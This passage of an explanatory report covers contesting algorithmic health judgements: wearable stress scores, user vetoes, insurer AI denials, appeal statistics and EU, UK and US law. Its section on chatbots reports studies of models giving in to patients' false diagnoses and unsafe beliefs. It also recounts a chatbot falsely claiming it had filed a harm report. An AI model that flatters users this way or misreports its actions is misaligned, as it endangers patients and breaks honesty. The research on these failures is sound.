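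| Shared model | How the software interprets everyone's data | The company adds her evening to its training data | Her answers distort other people's results or expose private information |

A simple version of the personal model shows how this could work. Suppose that 60% of other wearers with a reading like Ruth's report feeling stressed. The app gives this starting figure the weight of ten evenings, then updates it with her own answers. If she has confirmed feeling stressed on s evenings and denied it on n, the estimate for the next such evening is:

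p = (6 + s) / (10 + s + n)

The app shows an alert only if p is above 50%. After Ruth rejects two alerts, p falls to 6/12, or exactly 50%, so the alerts stop.

Stopping the alerts after two rejections is quick, but it may be a mistake. Suppose Ruth feels stressed on 12 of 20 evenings that would trigger an alert and, like many people, presses a button only when the alert is wrong. Her first two rejections stop the alerts, even though most would have been right, and she can no longer confirm any. The app needs a "yes" button as prominent as the "no" button, and it should occasionally show a neutral question after the alerts have stopped.

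Using corrections to change the shared model requires more caution. One person's correction among a million will make no difference that she can notice, so the company still needs to correct the result she sees. People who send corrections may also differ from those who don't. If heavy drinkers reject an alcohol alert more often than they confirm it, a model trained on their answers will get worse at recognising heavy drinking. A company should ask permission to use corrections for training, and check them against better evidence where it exists.

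Ruth will probably not know how deep her correction went unless the company tells her. This becomes a serious problem if the correction disappears. An app may recalculate old scores after an update and overwrite her label. Her clinic may delete the other patient's depressive episode from its copy of her record, and a nightly import from the hospital may then restore it.

A delete button is worse than no button if the deleted entry returns the next day. Without the button, Ruth would have phoned the clinic about the false episode. With it, she sees the episode disappear and has no reason to check again, so the false entry is still in her record when her doctor opens it a month later. On the watch, a correction that doesn't last may make the wearer less willing to try again. She could have ignored the score if there were no button, but instead she has made an effort and seen it achieve nothing,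 like the dogs that pressed a panel that did not stop the shocks. Nobody has tested whether a useless button has this effect on people who use health products, but the problem at the clinic exists either way.

A lasting correction need not apply to every similar reading. The label for the evening of the play should never revert unless Ruth changes it. A similar reading next week is a new event, so the system should use her earlier answer as evidence without assuming that the same label applies.

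### A veto and a reduced service

In *Beyond Detection* (2026), Chen and Zhao propose giving users of mental health software "algorithmic veto power", which would let them confirm, change or reject an inference before the software acts on it. They argue that sensor data, behaviour and self-reports are each partial evidence of mental health, and that none can serve as ground truth alone. When these sources conflict, the software should show the user the conflict instead of averaging the sources.

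In one example, a student's watch detects signs of stress although she reports feeling calm. The software shows her both the reading and her report, and asks whether something explains the difference. She answers that she had caffeine before an exam. In another, a workplace system infers burnout from an employee's poor sleep and messaging habits. Before the system shares anything with a manager, the employee explains that he is temporarily caring for a relative, and it offers him private help instead.

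Chen and Zhao set three limits on the veto. It applies only to interpretations and actions, so rejecting an inference does not delete the data behind it. It should take little effort to use, so minor feedback needs no confirmation, but anything irreversible needs explicit consent. It is weaker when someone may be in danger. The software should then check in with the user, offer crisis resources if the risk remains, and contact other people only under a plan agreed in advance. This fits the earlier calculation about crisis flags, in which a dismissal was a good reason to remove the label but not to withdraw gentle help.

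The first limit could mislead someone who rejects "possible burnout" into assuming that the record of her bad nights has gone too, so the screen needs a separate control for deleting data. Chen and Zhao are also not entirely clear about how long a veto lasts. They advise applying overrides only to the current situation, but in the student's case the software uses her answer to avoid overreacting to similar patterns later. The software can do both if it treats her answer as a reason to ask her next time, rather than as proof that she is calm whenever her heart speeds up.

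Their other proposal, "graceful degradation", is for people who restrict their data. Ruth might switch off heart tracking during a bad month. The app would continue with short questionnaires, show her which evidence is missing and make more modest claims. This pattern suits services that are still useful with less data. It fails if the company locks unrelated features until she switches tracking back on, or if the app keeps making predictions with the same confidence. If people tend to switch off tracking when they feel worse, a model could also use the gap to predict low mood. To respect Ruth's choice, the company would have to prevent this.

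Chen and Zhao present this as a design vocabulary for future research and state that nobody has validated it. They chose their 24 studies with these ideas already in mind, and acknowledge that studies with contrary results are probably underrepresented. They propose testing the veto with diary studies that record how often people use it and what happens afterwards. Researchers could test the reduced service by removing data sources one after another and checking whether the help remains useful.

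### Reflection for people in distress

A veto is useful only to someone who feels able to disagree. Pendse and colleagues review evidence that acute distress makes it harder to think over new information and easier to accept it as fact, particularly from an apparent authority. They describe a user who stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her she "wasn't actually schizophrenic". A reject button would not have helped her, because she did not want to reject the answer.

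"Reflective interpretability" is a proposed way of designing mental health chatbots so that people interpret the answers instead of treating them as instructions. It has three parts. Users should be able to make sense of how an answer came about, they should know in advance what the chatbot will not do, and the design should encourage them to consider what the answer means for their own lives.

Pendse and colleagues borrow four methods from mental health care. In the first, role induction, a therapist starts by explaining what therapy involves. If Ruth has been using a chatbot for help with spreadsheets and starts describing her panic attacks, the chatbot could show a short explanation of how it produces answers, what support it can't offer and why she remains the expert on her own experience. It would then ask what kind of help she wants.

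Advance directives are instructions that people write while they are well, for use in a crisis. They are one way to prepare for mania, when a person may sincerely reject every warning. Someone with bipolar disorder could write, "If I sleep less than four hours for three nights and say I feel wonderful, suggest that I call my sister." If she later dismissed the warning, she would be disagreeing with her own earlier judgement as well as the software's.

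Titration means adjusting a treatment according to how the patient responds. A chatbot could similarly show how it would have answered in the style of another kind of therapy, and let the user choose which suits her. Another method is a proper way to report harm. Pendse and colleagues call this "recourse", a term they use for more than advice on getting a better result. They describe a man who tried to report that ChatGPT had drawn him into delusions. The chatbot led him to believe, falsely, that it had filed a report, and the company's support staff sent standard replies. Pendse and colleagues want a team to investigate such reports and tell the person what went wrong.

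These methods could drive people away, since many use chatbots because they can start typing without filling in forms. Showing users the model's intermediate reasoning could also make them feel manipulated, for example if they read that its next step is to change their beliefs. Pendse and colleagues report no trial of their own, but they call for more research and suggest measuring whether people feel more in control of their care and whether they remain willing to use the service.

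### Chatbots that agree too easily

Conversation seems the most natural way to contest a result. Ruth can ask why the clinic flagged her, mention her ankle, and ask whether that changes anything. The chatbot can explain the result, ask for missing details and revise its assessment. This suits complicated cases and people who dislike forms. It fails when the chatbot changes its answer merely because she objected.

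A chatbot that gives in to everyone who disputes its judgements is not negotiating, because it is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Like an insurer that rejects every appeal, it responds the same way whether or not the challenge is correct. Its agreement is therefore no evidence that a user is right, and she cannot use it to persuade her doctor.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Fanous and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), call it progressive when the model moves towards a correct answer and regressive when it moves away from one. In their tests on mathematics and medical questions, models gave way in about 58% of cases, moving to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in 15%. Although most of these changes were corrections, a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which kind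 of change she has caused.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. After each model gave its likely diagnoses, a simulated patient insisted three times on a different one without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as the most likely one in 23.2% of conversations, and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5%. When the patient's suggestion was close to the right answer, the models adopted it 32.1% of the time.

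The free models behind the two most widely used chat assistants did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the patient's close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, so it often abandoned its own answer without accepting the patient's. Some models also accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so half the time, while Sonnet 5 never did.

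Patients who voiced mild doubt without suggesting a diagnosis changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most patients who suggested one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar but weaker effect outside medicine, where the question "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

Models are more likely to support a user's unsafe belief when the user persists. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 five-turn health conversations in which the user held an unsafe belief, such as that a worrying symptom did not need medical care. The models supported the belief in 5.9% of their first answers, 58.5% of answers after the user cited personal experience, and 75.7% of answers in the fifth turn, when the user demanded agreement. An explicit instruction not to give way reduced unsafe agreement across all turns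 from 58.0% to 43.9%, but 77.8% of conversations with that instruction still contained at least one unsafe answer.

Other tests have found much lower rates. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five models. After a model had answered a medical question correctly, a single challenge made it change its answer 6.99% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in only 0.41% of trials, yet in Joy and Farhan's conversations it supported unsafe beliefs in 34.9% of its answers. The two studies measured different things, and five turns of pressure are harder to resist than one. A company that tests its chatbot with one polite objection may therefore learn little about how the chatbot will respond to a frightened patient who keeps arguing.

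Ping and colleagues also found that models gave in more often to users who offered no evidence (8.69%) than to those who cited several fabricated sources (5.67%). The fake sources seem to have prompted more scrutiny. Users who claimed to be doctors succeeded more often than those who presented themselves as laypeople, although both groups argued for equally false claims.

Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, his AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. Two doctors whose study the AI had cited told his son that the AI was wrong. By the time Riley accepted treatment, it was too late, and he died of his cancer.

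### Recording a disagreement or changing an assessment

Making chatbots stubborn would also be a mistake, since Ruth may be right. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reserves its top score for a model that neither gives in nor becomes rigid, and that respectfully explains the clinical reasons for disagreeing. A workable rule is to record every disagreement but change an assessment only on evidence:

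1. Save what the person says in her own words, whether or not it changes anything.
2. If she is describing a present feeling, accept her description unless there is specific evidence against it.
3. If she supplies a new fact, reassess the case with that fact included and tell her what changed.
4. If she only disagrees, keep the assessment, explain the reasons for it, tell her what evidence would change it and offer human review.

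Probability theory explains why repetition should not count as new evidence. The odds of depression are the chance that a person has it divided by the chance that she doesn't. A statement should change those odds according to how much more common it is among people with depression than among people without it:

new odds = old odds × P(statement | depressed) / P(statement | not depressed)

At the clinic, the estimated probability that Ruth has depression is 22%, or odds of 0.28. Suppose that 60% of people with depression would say "I don't think I'm depressed", and so would 80% of people without it. Her denial multiplies the odds by 0.75 and lowers the estimate to about 17.5%, still just above the clinic's cutoff of 17%. Repeating the denial adds almost no evidence, because someone who has said it once will usually say it again. But a chatbot that counted four denials as separate pieces of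 evidence would lower the estimate to 8% and drop the flag.

Now suppose Ruth explains that her ankle has kept her at home and that she still looks forward to seeing her niece. If that answer is three times as common among people without depression, it lowers the estimate from 22% to about 9%. This is close to the chatbot's result, but this time she has given a reason that her doctor can check.

Telling the chatbot to follow this rule would probably not be enough, because such instructions achieved little in Joy and Farhan's tests. A developer could separate the conversation from the assessment. The chatbot would turn what Ruth said into a list of facts for her to approve, and a second program would assess those facts without seeing how often or how angrily she had objected. Chen and Zhao propose a similar separation for sensor data, in which the language model receives only the difference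 between two sources and must leave the interpretation to the user. Both designs still need testing. The second program could make mistakes, and a chatbot could leave an important fact off the list.

### Ruth's stress alert, redesigned

Ruth's watch currently shows "high stress, 81" for the evening of the school play. The redesign first changes the wording to "Your body was unusually active between 7.10 and 8.25 p.m. Excitement, exercise, caffeine and stress can all cause this." The new screen shows the score as a point on her usual range for that time of day, and she can tap once to see the number. Nothing happens if she ignores the screen.

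The question "How did you feel?" appears below the text, with the choices "stressed", "excited", "calm", "something else" and "skip". All five buttons are the same size. Ruth chooses "something else", types "happy" and adds "niece's play" in an optional box. The question comes before any label because the experiments on feedback suggest that telling people they are stressed can influence what they report.

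The next screen shows what her answer has changed. Her diary entry for the evening now reads "Body active, felt happy", and the evening no longer counts towards her weekly total of stressful hours. Another question lets her choose whether the watch uses her answer to interpret similar evenings. If she agrees, the answer enters her personal model, and she can remove it later. A separate switch, off by default, lets the company use her answer to train the shared model.

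The company then stores the correction apart from the score, so that recalculating one cannot erase the other:

| Part of the record | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Heart data from 7.10 to 8.25 p.m. and the score of 81 | Nobody, though Ruth can delete it |
| Software's interpretation | "Body unusually active", with the version of the software | The company, which keeps the earlier version |
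| Ruth's account | "Happy", "niece's play" and the time she entered them | Ruth |
| Displayed entry | "Body active, felt happy" | Ruth |
| Reach | This evening, and her personal model if she agreed | Ruth |
| Sharing | Nobody else | Ruth |

After each update, the company checks that every displayed entry still matches the wearer's own account. If the new software classifies the evening differently, it can add a note but cannot restore the label "stressed".

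A week later, Ruth has a similar reading during a dinner with friends. The watch shows the neutral message and the question again, because this evening may have been different. If such readings continue for ten days, the watch can point out that her body has been unusually active and suggest rest, even if she has marked every evening as happy. The suggestion concerns her body and does not contradict what she has said about her feelings.

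If she later shows her doctor the data, the exported file will have her account on the same line as the score, so the doctor cannot open a chart of the 81s without also seeing "happy".

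## Appeals and legal rights when an institution decides about someone's health

Ruth can change what her watch displays about her evening at the play, but only her insurer can restart the payments for her therapy, so she has to appeal. The best evidence on how such appeals turn out comes from American health insurance, because the government requires some insurers to count them.

### How software enters a coverage decision

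An American insurer can review a patient's care at three points. Before treatment, it can require approval, known as prior authorisation. During treatment, it can carry out a concurrent review, as Ruth's insurer did when it counted 24 sessions and stopped paying. It can also wait until treatment is over to decide whether to pay the bill.

Software can play a part at every point. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, in which 84% of the insurers used AI or machine learning for some task. Some programs only check that a form is complete or that a billing code fits the plan's rules. Others predict how long a patient will need care, or recommend a refusal.

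A person may still sign the decision, but Disability Rights Florida's *Self-Advocacy in AI-Driven Decisions* (2026), a guide for patients, warns that software may already have shaped what that person saw and whether the request was flagged. A reviewer who sees "exceeds 20 sessions, recommend ending" in Ruth's file before reading the therapist's notes has to find a reason to continue the therapy, rather than a reason to stop it.

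Doctors also use AI to write up appointments and prepare requests for payment. An error the AI introduces in one of these summaries can therefore lead to an error in the insurer's decision.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023, his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program from United's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others.

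The plaintiffs allege that United used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement, which United denies. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for United's health services business, who said that the tool is "used as a guide" to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

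No court has decided which account is true. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the federal district court in Minnesota dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. According to the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the remaining claims concern United's plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs say that United broke this promise.

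| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | The plaintiffs | United denies it, and the court has left it for later |
| Patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only 0.2% appealed | The plaintiffs | Unproven |
| Managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate | Internal documents, according to the health news outlet STAT | Press report |
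| United's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | A Senate investigation | The court cited it, but the rise does not prove that the program caused the refusals |

The surviving claims are narrow. The plaintiffs have to prove only that United did not make decisions in the way it had promised, so United could not defend itself by showing that its estimates were accurate. A victory would not by itself establish that patients like Lokken needed more days of care.

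The discovery order fits this focus on how United used the program. United has to hand over documents about what it designed nH Predict to do, who oversaw the program, and how United evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. It does not have to hand over the program's source code, data, rules or the medical guidelines behind it.

A lawsuit may change how an insurer behaves, but this one is moving too slowly to help a patient who needs care this month. An *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and listed about December 2027 as the expected date for the case to be ready for trial. In September, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge allowed United to amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked both sides to propose new dates for other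 steps. Two people who were plaintiffs in early 2025, Carol Clemens and William Hull, have since died, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists the representatives of their estates instead.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Published figures on appeals differ widely. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, surveyed 4,589 adults with private insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses official data on private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) uses official data on HealthCare.gov, where people buy their own insurance.

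| | Commonwealth Fund survey | Medicare Advantage | HealthCare.gov plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What insurers refused | Care or payment in the past year, for 21% of respondents or their families | 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation, in whole or part | About 85 million claims from providers in the plans' networks |
| Share appealed | About half | 11.5% | Less than 1% |
| Result of appeals | Before treatment: 30% won the care requested and 25% won different care. After treatment: 33% got the bill reduced or cancelled | Insurers reversed 80.7%, in whole or part | Insurers reversed about a third |

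Part of the gap comes from what each source counts. The survey relies on memory, and people are more likely to remember a refusal that mattered. Some may also count an argument on the phone as a challenge. The HealthCare.gov data include refusals of duplicate claims and forms with missing details, which few patients would bother to contest. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave in those data were about whether care was medically necessary, while 25% were administrative and 36% were listed as "other".

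Insurers also differ from each other. Within Medicare Advantage, Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the refusals that people appealed, and Centene reversed 95.5%.

Even a successful appeal takes time. Nearly 80% of people in the survey who had received a decision about care they had not yet had waited at least two weeks for it. Ruth sees her therapist weekly, so a two-week wait would mean missing two sessions or paying for them herself. Among all respondents whose insurer had refused prior authorisation, 41% said the refusal delayed their care and 28% said a health problem got worse.

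### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter points out that this figure is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, so it leaves out refusals that nobody challenged.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests. Patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80. Assume that every reversal corrects a mistake and every refusal upheld on appeal was right. Then 80 refusals were wrong, 20 were right, and nobody has checked the other 900. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were right, to 98%, if all 900 were wrong.

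In general, if people appeal a share a of refusals, and a share r of those appeals succeed, then:

a × r ≤ share of refusals that were wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

| | Appealed | Reversed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

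Even if the plaintiffs' figures are correct, the program could be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate of the program's error rate. But the sickest patients, who may have the strongest cases, may also have the least energy to appeal.

The assumption behind the table is also generous. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent a document that was missing from the request. In that case the refusal was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had, though it was wrong about the patient. An insurer might also give in because arguing costs more than paying, or uphold a mistaken refusal. If reviewers' decisions could be wrong in either direction, the figures alone set no limits.

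Appeal figures are still worth publishing. Medicare Advantage insurers changed roughly 380,000 decisions on appeal in 2024, which is a lot of delayed care whatever the cause. Estimating the error rate would require outside checks like those described earlier. Suppose independent clinicians check a random 100 of the 900 and find 20 wrong. The estimate for all 1,000 becomes 80 plus 180 wrong decisions, or 26%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 33%, but that range is much narrower than 8% to 98%.

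### People who never appeal

Many people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who did not appeal thought it would make no difference. Others doubted they had the right to appeal, or did not know whom to contact. Oscar, who took part in one of its focus groups, was busy and worried about his credit record, so he paid for laboratory tests that his insurer had refused to cover. Mary, who was in her twenties, avoided going back to the doctor because she expected another refusal.

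People know even less about external review, in which someone independent of the insurer re-examines a refusal. In a 2023 survey that KFF describes, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a case to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. People with HealthCare.gov plans took only about 4% of their failed appeals further.

The 80% success rate for appeals may not apply to Oscar and Mary, because it comes from older people's requests for prior authorisation and covers only those who chose to appeal. Nobody knows how often people who did not appeal would have won. In the survey, about a third of challenges ended in another refusal, so people who expect to lose are not always wrong.

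Research on people with less power suggests that information alone would not be enough. For *Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues studied how people in rural India pursued claims to land and how people in American cities sought affordable housing. Both groups faced serious barriers to following up a case or contesting a decision, and relied on intermediaries such as charity workers and lawyers. Karusala and colleagues compare this help to "accompaniment" in global health, where a helper stays with a patient for as long as the problem lasts. They argue that institutions should take on more of the work of preventing wrongful refusals and making it possible to contest them.

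Their study was not about health insurance, but Ruth's appeal would involve much the same work. Someone has to get her therapist's notes, send them to the right department, ring if nothing happens and ring again if the insurer loses them. Giving her a leaflet about her rights would not get this work done. Some American states pay people to help. The Commonwealth Fund reports that 31 states and the District of Columbia have consumer assistance programmes, although federal funding for them has ended, and that Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021.

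### Appeal letters written by AI

KFF describes AI tools, some of them free, that draft an appeal letter from a patient's records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. These should help people who know that they can appeal but cannot face writing the letter. They do less for someone who thinks an appeal is pointless. They also cannot supply a fact that neither the records nor the patient mentions, so Ruth would still have to think of telling the tool about her second operation.

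A fluent letter can also contain errors, and if it cites a guideline that does not exist, the insurer has an easy reason to dismiss the rest. Privacy is another risk. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies to insurers, health care providers and clearinghouses that process their data, but not to most technology companies, so a patient who uploads her therapy notes to an app may lose the law's protection.

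If the tools catch on, they will make reversal rates even harder to interpret. Suppose that 260 of the insurer's 1,000 refusals in the earlier example are wrong. At first, 100 people appeal and the insurer corrects 80 mistakes. Once letters are easy to write, 500 people appeal, 200 of them with good cases, and the insurer reverses all 200 of those refusals. It now corrects more than twice as many mistakes, but its reversal rate has fallen from 80% to 40%. An insurer could cite the lower rate as proof that its decisions had improved, even though its initial decisions had not changed.

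The insurer also has five times as many letters to read. Unless it hires more reviewers, it will either give each appeal a fifth of the attention or use software to sort them. AI would then both write and screen the appeals, and a patient with an unusual case might find it no easier to reach a person.

### What American law requires

In the United States, Ruth's rights depend on who provides her insurance. Most private plans have to offer an internal appeal and then an external review whose result binds the insurer. But according to the Commonwealth Fund, federal rules limit external review to refusals based on medical necessity. If Ruth's insurer stops covering her therapy because it says she no longer needs it, she can ask for an external review, but she may not be able to if it stops because her plan covers only 20 sessions.

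Federal rules on AI are sparse. Since 2023, Medicare Advantage regulations have barred insurers from judging medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. The federal law ERISA requires a "full and fair" review for insurance through an employer, but KFF notes that no guidance or regulation yet explains what this means when the insurer uses AI.

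Four states went further in 2025 by passing laws against using AI to refuse care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's requires a health care provider to review a request independently before an insurer refuses it. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make any refusal based on medical necessity, and Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* lists seven states that adopted rules in 2026. The largest group of these rules takes effect on 1 January 2027.

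Most of these laws regulate the insurer's first decision, but Pennsylvania also gives patients a way to challenge it. They can request an independent external review of a refusal through an online form, according to Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*. People can learn whom to contact from the form, which removes at least one of the obstacles that the survey found.

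However, state insurance laws generally don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, because ERISA exempts those plans. Most workers with insurance from their employer are in such plans. If Ruth's employer funds her plan, Arizona's requirement may not protect her even if she lives in Arizona.

The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva has proposed a way around this problem, and Monahan (2026) reviews her proposal with approval in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*. States would regulate coverage software as a product, much as the FDA regulates risky medical devices. The vendor would have to validate the software before selling it, monitor it afterwards and disclose enough to support patients' appeals. Because these duties would fall on the vendor rather than the health plan, ERISA might not override them, though Oliva accepts that courts could disagree.

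The federal government may also try to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them, and the Trump administration has asked Congress for legislation to override those it considers cumbersome. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that executive orders alone cannot override state laws. According to KFF, it remains unclear which state protections a federal law could or should remove.

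### What European law requires

European law regulates the use of personal data, so it applies to watches and clinics as well as insurers. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) trace the right to contest back to the EU Charter's guarantee of a hearing, a Council of Europe convention on data protection, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

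Four provisions matter most to Ruth:

| Provision | What it gives a person | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | A copy of her data and, for automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved | The right to the logic is clearest for decisions that Article 22 covers |
| GDPR Article 16 | Correction of inaccurate data, and completion of incomplete data | An estimate or opinion may not count as inaccurate |
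| GDPR Article 22 | Protection from significant decisions made solely by automated means and, where the law allows them by contract or consent, human intervention and a chance to contest | It does not apply if a person really made the decision |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a significant decision | It covers only some systems, and gives no right to a new decision |

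Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the GDPR rights. In the first, from December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could be left unprotected, because the agency would have no obligations to them and the bank would not know how the score was produced.

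If a court applied this rule to nH Predict, United could not win just by calling the program a guide. The court would ask how strongly United's staff relied on it, and a target of staying within 1% of the estimate would be relevant evidence.

The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. Giving her a mathematical formula would not meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

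The ruling supports the argument by Freiesleben and colleagues that Europeans already have legal rights to some of the evidence they need to contest a decision. Ruth's insurer would have to say more than "clinical criteria". An explanation such as "you would have kept your therapy with 20 sessions or fewer" might satisfy the court, but as the earlier examples showed, it would not prove that the refusal was wrong.

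Unlike Article 22, Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision on the basis of the software's output, but it covers only systems on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, and software that prices health insurance or assesses the risk of insuring someone. It does not clearly include a private insurer's decision to stop paying for therapy. Article 86 also does not cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, as the clinic's might be, because that software falls under a separate part of the Act.

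The timing of Article 86 is also uncertain. The main rules for the listed systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter the Commission wanted to delay, but it depends on that chapter to define "high-risk". Anyone relying on it should check the current timetable. The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to automate decisions about contracts, even when a person could have made them.

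### What changed in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows companies to make significant decisions by automated means if they tell the person about the decision, let her put her case, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. These rules took effect in February 2026.

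The reform changes less in health than elsewhere. If a decision relies even partly on health data, a company still needs the person's explicit consent or has to meet a much stricter test involving substantial public interest. A British insurer could not automate its refusal of Ruth merely by adding a button to contest it.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". This is clearer than the European wording, but a minister can define by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. Ruth's rights could therefore expand or shrink without a new Act of Parliament.

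### Whether a stress score is a decision

Suppose Ruth lives in the EU and tries to use Article 22 to contest her watch's score of 81. She would have to show that the score was a decision, that software alone made it, and that it had a legal effect on her or affected her in a similarly significant way. She could easily show the second, but would almost certainly fail on the third, because the score annoyed her for an evening and didn't change anything she was entitled to.

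Under the SCHUFA ruling, the answer can depend on how the score is used. If her insurer bought the watch's data and stopped paying for therapy whenever a customer's average stress fell below a certain level, calculating the score could itself count as the decision. The watchmaker might then owe her an explanation of the score and a way to contest it.

If the clinic's flag only leads her doctor to ask a few questions, it is hard to call it a decision with significant effects. If it automatically moves her to another waiting list or stops a repeat prescription, it probably is one, since European data protection regulators cite access to health services as an example of a significant effect. The mood app's prediction is like the stress score unless somebody acts on it. The insurer's refusal plainly has significant effects, so that dispute would be about whether a person made it.

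This roughly matches the ethical case, which was stronger against insurers than against watchmakers. But it leaves Ruth with no legal way to contest a label she finds insulting and false, unless she can have it corrected.

### Whether an inference can be inaccurate

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected without having to show that anyone made a decision. It works well for the other patient's depressive episode in Ruth's record. She can ask the clinic to restrict its use of the data while it checks the entry. After correcting the entry, the clinic generally has to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, which would help if the hospital's copy kept restoring the error.

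Inferences are harder to contest. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, but this did not entitle him to correct his wrong answers. Whether data are accurate depends on their purpose, and an exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, including any mistakes. He could have demanded a correction if the examiners had mixed up his script with someone else's.

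Ruth's estimated 22% chance of depression is like the examiner's comment. If the clinic gave the software another patient's history, the mistake is like mixing up the scripts, and she can demand a new estimate. If every recorded fact is right, the clinic can reply that its record accurately states what the software calculated. She may disagree with the estimate, as she may with an opinion, but that does not make the record inaccurate.

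The same reply is weaker for the stress score. The watchmaker could say that 81 is what its software produced. But if the company sells the score as a way to identify stressful moments, one purpose of the data is to show when Ruth was stressed, and "high stress" is false for that purpose. Neither Nowak's case nor the credit rulings settles the matter for wearables, so her claim is arguable at best.

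Ruth would also have to prove that the data are inaccurate. A 2025 Court of Justice ruling about a transgender refugee in Hungary would help her somewhat. The authorities had refused to correct the person's recorded gender without proof of surgery. The Court held that an authority can ask for the evidence reasonably needed to establish that data are inaccurate, but cannot demand surgery. By analogy, a company could ask Ruth how she had felt, but should not ask for a laboratory test of her happiness, since none exists.

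Article 16 also lets people complete incomplete data, including by adding a statement, which may help her more. The mood app's record of two weeks at home is accurate, but it is incomplete for judging her mood because it leaves out her ankle. She could insist that the company add this fact, though Article 16 does not clearly require the company's software to use it.

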